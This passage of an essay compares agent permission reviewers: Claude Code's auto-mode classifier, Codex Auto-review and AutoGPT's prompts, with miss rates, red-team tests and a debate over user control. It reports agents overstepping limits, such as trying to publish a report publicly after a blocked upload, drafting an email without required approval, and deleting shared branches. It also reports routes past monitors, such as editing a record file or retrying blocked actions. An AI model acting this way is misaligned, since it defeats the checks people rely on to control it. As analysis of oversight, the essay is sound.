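2. Claude Code compares each proposed action with the user's own rules, and a match usually settles the matter. It suspends allow rules that are broad enough to permit any code, so a rule that allows all Python commands doesn't let clean_data.py skip the review.
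3. Reading and editing files inside the project folder needs no review, apart from a few protected files. Claude can therefore write clean_data.py freely.
4. Running the program takes a shell command, and that goes to the classifier, which allows or blocks it.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's earlier actions. It doesn't receive Claude's explanations or the contents of pages and files that Claude has read. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they can't sway the decision, and the contents so that hostile text can't reach the classifier directly. AutoGPT, by contrast, showed users the model's reasoning just above the approval prompt.

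Without this material, the classifier can't check some details of the agent's actions. If the agent tries to cancel a job, for example, the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it made up. Anthropic tested a version that received everything, but it was worse at detecting overreach.

The classifier also has more information than AutoGPT's users had when the model asked to run a file. Claude wrote clean_data.py during the session, so the classifier receives the code along with Claude's other actions, and it is instructed to judge what a file will do when it runs, regardless of its name. This should work less well for a program that was already in the project, because the classifier doesn't receive the contents of files that Claude only reads.

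The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick decision to allow or block an action and is biased toward blocking. The second reasons through the case, but runs only if the first flags the action. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary actions and missed 6.6 percent of real overreach. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4 percent but raised misses to 17 percent.

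Missing a few more bad actions to avoid stopping so many harmless ones was probably necessary, because harmless actions are so common. If one action in a thousand goes too far, then among 10,000 actions the first stage would catch about nine of the ten bad ones but also stop about 850 harmless ones, which few users would put up with. Both stages together would catch about eight bad actions and stop about 40 harmless ones.

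By default the classifier blocks a long list of actions, including permanently destroying files that existed before the session began and downloading code and running it, which was the core of Positive Security's attack on AutoGPT. It also blocks an agent from starting a separate agent that has neither human approval nor a sandbox, which would include launching AutoGPT in continuous mode on the host.

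Claude Code's classifier also considers what the user types in the conversation. If the user writes "don't push", it blocks attempts to publish code until the user lifts the ban. An approval has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" isn't enough unless the user also names the branch whose history the agent may overwrite. In AutoGPT, a comment at the prompt went only to the model, which could ignore it. Claude Code enforces such instructions more firmly, but when a session grows long, the program condenses its older parts, and the message containing the ban may disappear. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

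### What happens after a refusal

When the classifier blocks an action, it gives Claude a reason, usually the name of the rule that applied. Anthropic instructs Claude to look for a safer method and not to work around the block. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this, and Claude Code asked the user what to do.

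The user gets a notification about each block and can approve a retry from a list of recent ones. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and the approval prompts return. It resumes once the user approves the prompted action. Users also see a prompt when an action matches one of their own "ask" rules, or when Claude first tries to read a file outside the project folder.

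These limits matter because an agent can try again. If the classifier missed 17 percent of attempts and each attempt were independent, an agent that tried three ways of doing something forbidden would get at least one past it 43 percent of the time. The real figure may well be lower, since the classifier also receives the agent's earlier actions and three attempts in a row would look suspicious. Returning to a human is meant to cover the remaining cases.

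An unattended run has no human to take over, so Anthropic originally ended such a run when it reached the limit. By November, Anthropic had changed this so that the run continues but the blocked action stays blocked. An overeager agent can therefore keep looking for ways around the block for as long as the task lasts.

Refusals are fairly common. The payroll company Gusto told Anthropic that about 10 percent of its sessions since mid-May had included at least one. The rate of false alarms per action could still be low, because a session can contain hundreds of actions.

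### A reviewer at the edge of the sandbox

OpenAI instead put its reviewer at the sandbox boundary. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex can run commands inside the sandbox without review. When it needs to go beyond that boundary, a second Codex agent reviews the request in the user's place. OpenAI has this agent consider the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely effect. It should block actions such as sending secrets to untrusted places, searching for passwords and irreversibly destroying data.

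The two designs would treat clean_data.py differently. If the program overwrote the only copy of the sales figures, Codex would run it without review because the file is inside the project folder. Claude Code would send the command to its classifier, which might detect the loss. But if the program tried to contact an unknown website, Codex's sandbox would stop it whether or not anyone understood the code. In Claude Code without a sandbox, the outcome would depend on the classifier's decision.

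By default, the user still answers Codex's requests. Auto-review is an optional setting, which OpenAI turns on for its own staff. According to *Running Codex safely*, OpenAI also requires the sandbox, allows only expected internet destinations and requires approval before Codex contacts unfamiliar ones. The reviewer therefore doesn't decide everything, which seems wise given how reviewers have performed in tests.

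### How often the reviewer is wrong

Results vary so much between tests that a single error rate would mislead. The table lists the main ones for Claude Code's classifier.

| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 52 real overreaching actions | 17% | – |
| Anthropic: 10,000 ordinary actions by employees | – | 0.4% |
| Anthropic: 1,000 artificial attempts to send out private data | 5.7% | – |
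| Apollo Research: artificial attacks, before and after Anthropic's changes | 12%, then 7% | – |
| AmPermBench: all actions | 81.0% | – |
| AmPermBench: actions the classifier judged | 70.3% | 31.9% |

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode for two weeks at Anthropic's request. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, and Apollo then tested the improved classifier on other attacks that Anthropic had never received. The new version caught about half of the ones the old version had missed, but missed about 2 percent of the ones the old version had caught.

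AmPermBench, from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), is an independent test of auto mode. It uses 128 requests for work that keeps software systems running. Each request made the user's aim clear but left open its exact scope, how much damage it could do or how risky it was. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared auto mode's decision on each with a reference answer.

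Auto mode let through 81.0 percent of the actions it should have stopped. One cause is that 93 of the 253 actions were edits inside the project folder, which skip the third check, the classifier. When a command for removing leftover files was unavailable, agents often edited the file that recorded them, which had the same effect. On such cleanup tasks, auto mode missed 92.9 percent of the actions it should have stopped. AutoGPT had the reverse gap, since it checked its file commands but generated code could get around that check.

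Sending the edits to the classifier would not have solved the problem. Among the 160 actions it did judge, it blocked 29.7 percent of the dangerous ones and 31.9 percent of the harmless ones, so on these tasks a block was almost useless for telling whether an action was dangerous.

Ji and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17 percent, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests, which are less common in ordinary work. Anthropic has also replaced the classifier's model and added rules since April. But both sets of results point to the same weakness, which is judging whether the user has agreed to an action. Vague requests make that harder, and people often make them.

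Auto mode did much better in a commissioned test of planted instructions, where no attack got past it, but largely because of the models themselves. Even with no reviewer, an average of only 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so a reviewer had almost nothing left to catch. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative. Out of 720 attacks, 137 succeeded when Codex ran with full access and 42 when Auto-review was on, a reduction of about 70 percent. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these numbers.

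Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that, after a security researcher broke through auto mode, Anthropic responded by calling it a best-effort convenience and said the real boundary was operating-system isolation and network limits. A table showing zero successful attacks would lead a reader to expect stronger protection than Anthropic claimed.

### The dispute over control

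Anthropic argues that auto mode is safer than what people do at approval prompts. Its main evidence is the study in which hired testers approved most of the planted dangerous commands. Its engineers made a narrower claim when they introduced the feature, saying they intended it for people who would otherwise skip all checks and for tasks where careful approval isn't worth the trouble. The case is strong for the first group, since a reviewer that misses 17 percent of overreach is much better than none.

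A default also affects people who read their prompts. Claude Code shows some users who have chosen another starting mode a one-time offer to switch to auto mode. In manual mode, the prompt for a shell command also offers the answer "Yes, and switch to auto mode". Like "y -3" in AutoGPT, that answer approves one visible command and changes how the program handles all the later ones. In Claude Code a classifier checks the later commands, whereas AutoGPT had no check left. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but those who most need that advice may never open the settings, so a default is a poor way to deliver it.

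Michael and Roesner (2026) object on different grounds in *How Agents Ask for Permission*. They reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial products: the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, ChatGPT's agent mode, Claude Cowork and Codex. They found that companies tend to offer either constant prompts or a model that reviews actions with little transparency, and that users may have little or no control over that model.

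In one reported case, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, although the tool was set to "Needs approval". It said afterwards that it had inferred permission from the request. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users had no way to make sure it asked every time. ChatGPT's agent mode did not let users set any permissions for its remote browser.

The claim that users have little control fits the chatbot much better than Claude Code. Michael and Roesner note that Claude Code users can turn auto mode on and off freely. Users can also write rules that force a question or a refusal, list the services they trust, and print the classifier's rules. The complaint about transparency partly applies to Claude Code, because a refusal usually gives only the name of a rule, and users get no reason at all for an approval. Unlike a written rule, a model may also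 judge the same request differently on another day.

The two sides partly measure different things. Anthropic counts the dangerous actions that get through. Michael and Roesner ask who sets the limits and whether people can see and change them, but they didn't test which products prevent more harm. A reviewer could stop most dangerous actions while enforcing limits that users can't see or change. A user whose documents must never leave the computer needs to be able to see and change those limits, even if the reviewer is right 99 times in 100.

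Michael and Roesner don't think the academic proposals have solved this either. They checked whether 21 systems demand little effort from the user, state their policies formally and enforce them by fixed rules. None did all three, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

Wang and colleagues make the stronger argument that people can't be removed from these decisions. One of their reasons is that a user's request often leaves out information needed to judge an action, and a better model can't supply it. The errors in AmPermBench fit that argument well. Another reason is that whoever can trick the agent may also be able to trick the model that guards it. Anthropic's classifier partly addresses this because it doesn't receive the text that tricked the agent, but it does receive the agent's commands, which an attacker who controls the agent also controls.

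They also cited current practice, writing in April 2026 that none of the 21 deployed systems they examined relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe. Four months later, Anthropic made a model the usual judge in one of those systems. Users' rules still come first and repeated refusals still bring back the approval prompt, so the statement can still be defended as literally true, but it is no longer evidence that companies have found human approval irreplaceable.

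### Influence and resemblance

Like AutoGPT, the later agents have a setting that skips every approval prompt, a limit on unattended steps, lists of allowed and forbidden commands, and a way to approve future actions when answering a prompt. These similarities are weak evidence of influence, because command lists are much older than AutoGPT and almost anyone who builds an agent that asks too often will think of a way to make it stop. A statement by the builders, shared code or a citation would be better evidence.

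The builders give reasons drawn from their own products. Anthropic's account of auto mode begins with users who were tired of clicking "approve" or had turned off the prompts. It then cites incidents from the company's own log, such as an agent that deleted shared branches of a project after misreading an instruction. OpenAI cites productivity, because a team of agents can't stop every few minutes to wait for permission. These accounts suggest that both companies ran into AutoGPT's problem again with their own customers. AutoGPT could still have influenced them, since engineers working on agents in 2026 almost certainly knew of the best-known agent of 2023, and a company has little reason to credit it.

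Automated review had already been tried on AutoGPT in 2023, when Naihin and colleagues used a monitor to watch it during tests and stop unsafe actions. AutoGPT's self-feedback option was a cruder attempt. The most important difference between self-feedback and Anthropic's classifier is that the classifier judges the agent's actions without seeing its reasoning. The idea of automated review had also appeared in many other places by 2026. Wang and colleagues cite a count of 41 research works on defenses, 15 of which use a language model to judge whether an action matches what the user wants.

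AutoGPT's developers write in their documentation that the user still has to authorize every action, but that they hoped to give the agent more autonomy over time and "only require consent for select actions". Claude Code and Codex, which other companies built, now work in roughly this way.

The developers of AutoGPT Classic, the original program, no longer provide security fixes for it. They will try to merge contributions that pass the existing automatic tests, but this doesn't guarantee that anyone will repair a newly discovered flaw. The documentation still includes an older sentence about continuing development, so a newcomer could easily misread the project's status. The developers direct people who want to see what comes next to a newer product, the AutoGPT Platform.

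The latest version of Classic includes the fixes from 2023 and 2024, and users can expect no more. Flaws found since then in the third-party code it uses will remain unless the user replaces that code. The approval prompt doesn't help with those flaws, because it appears only for commands that the model proposes. Classic is still usable for studying how the first agents worked, preferably in a virtual machine with no personal files and with an API key that has a low spending limit.
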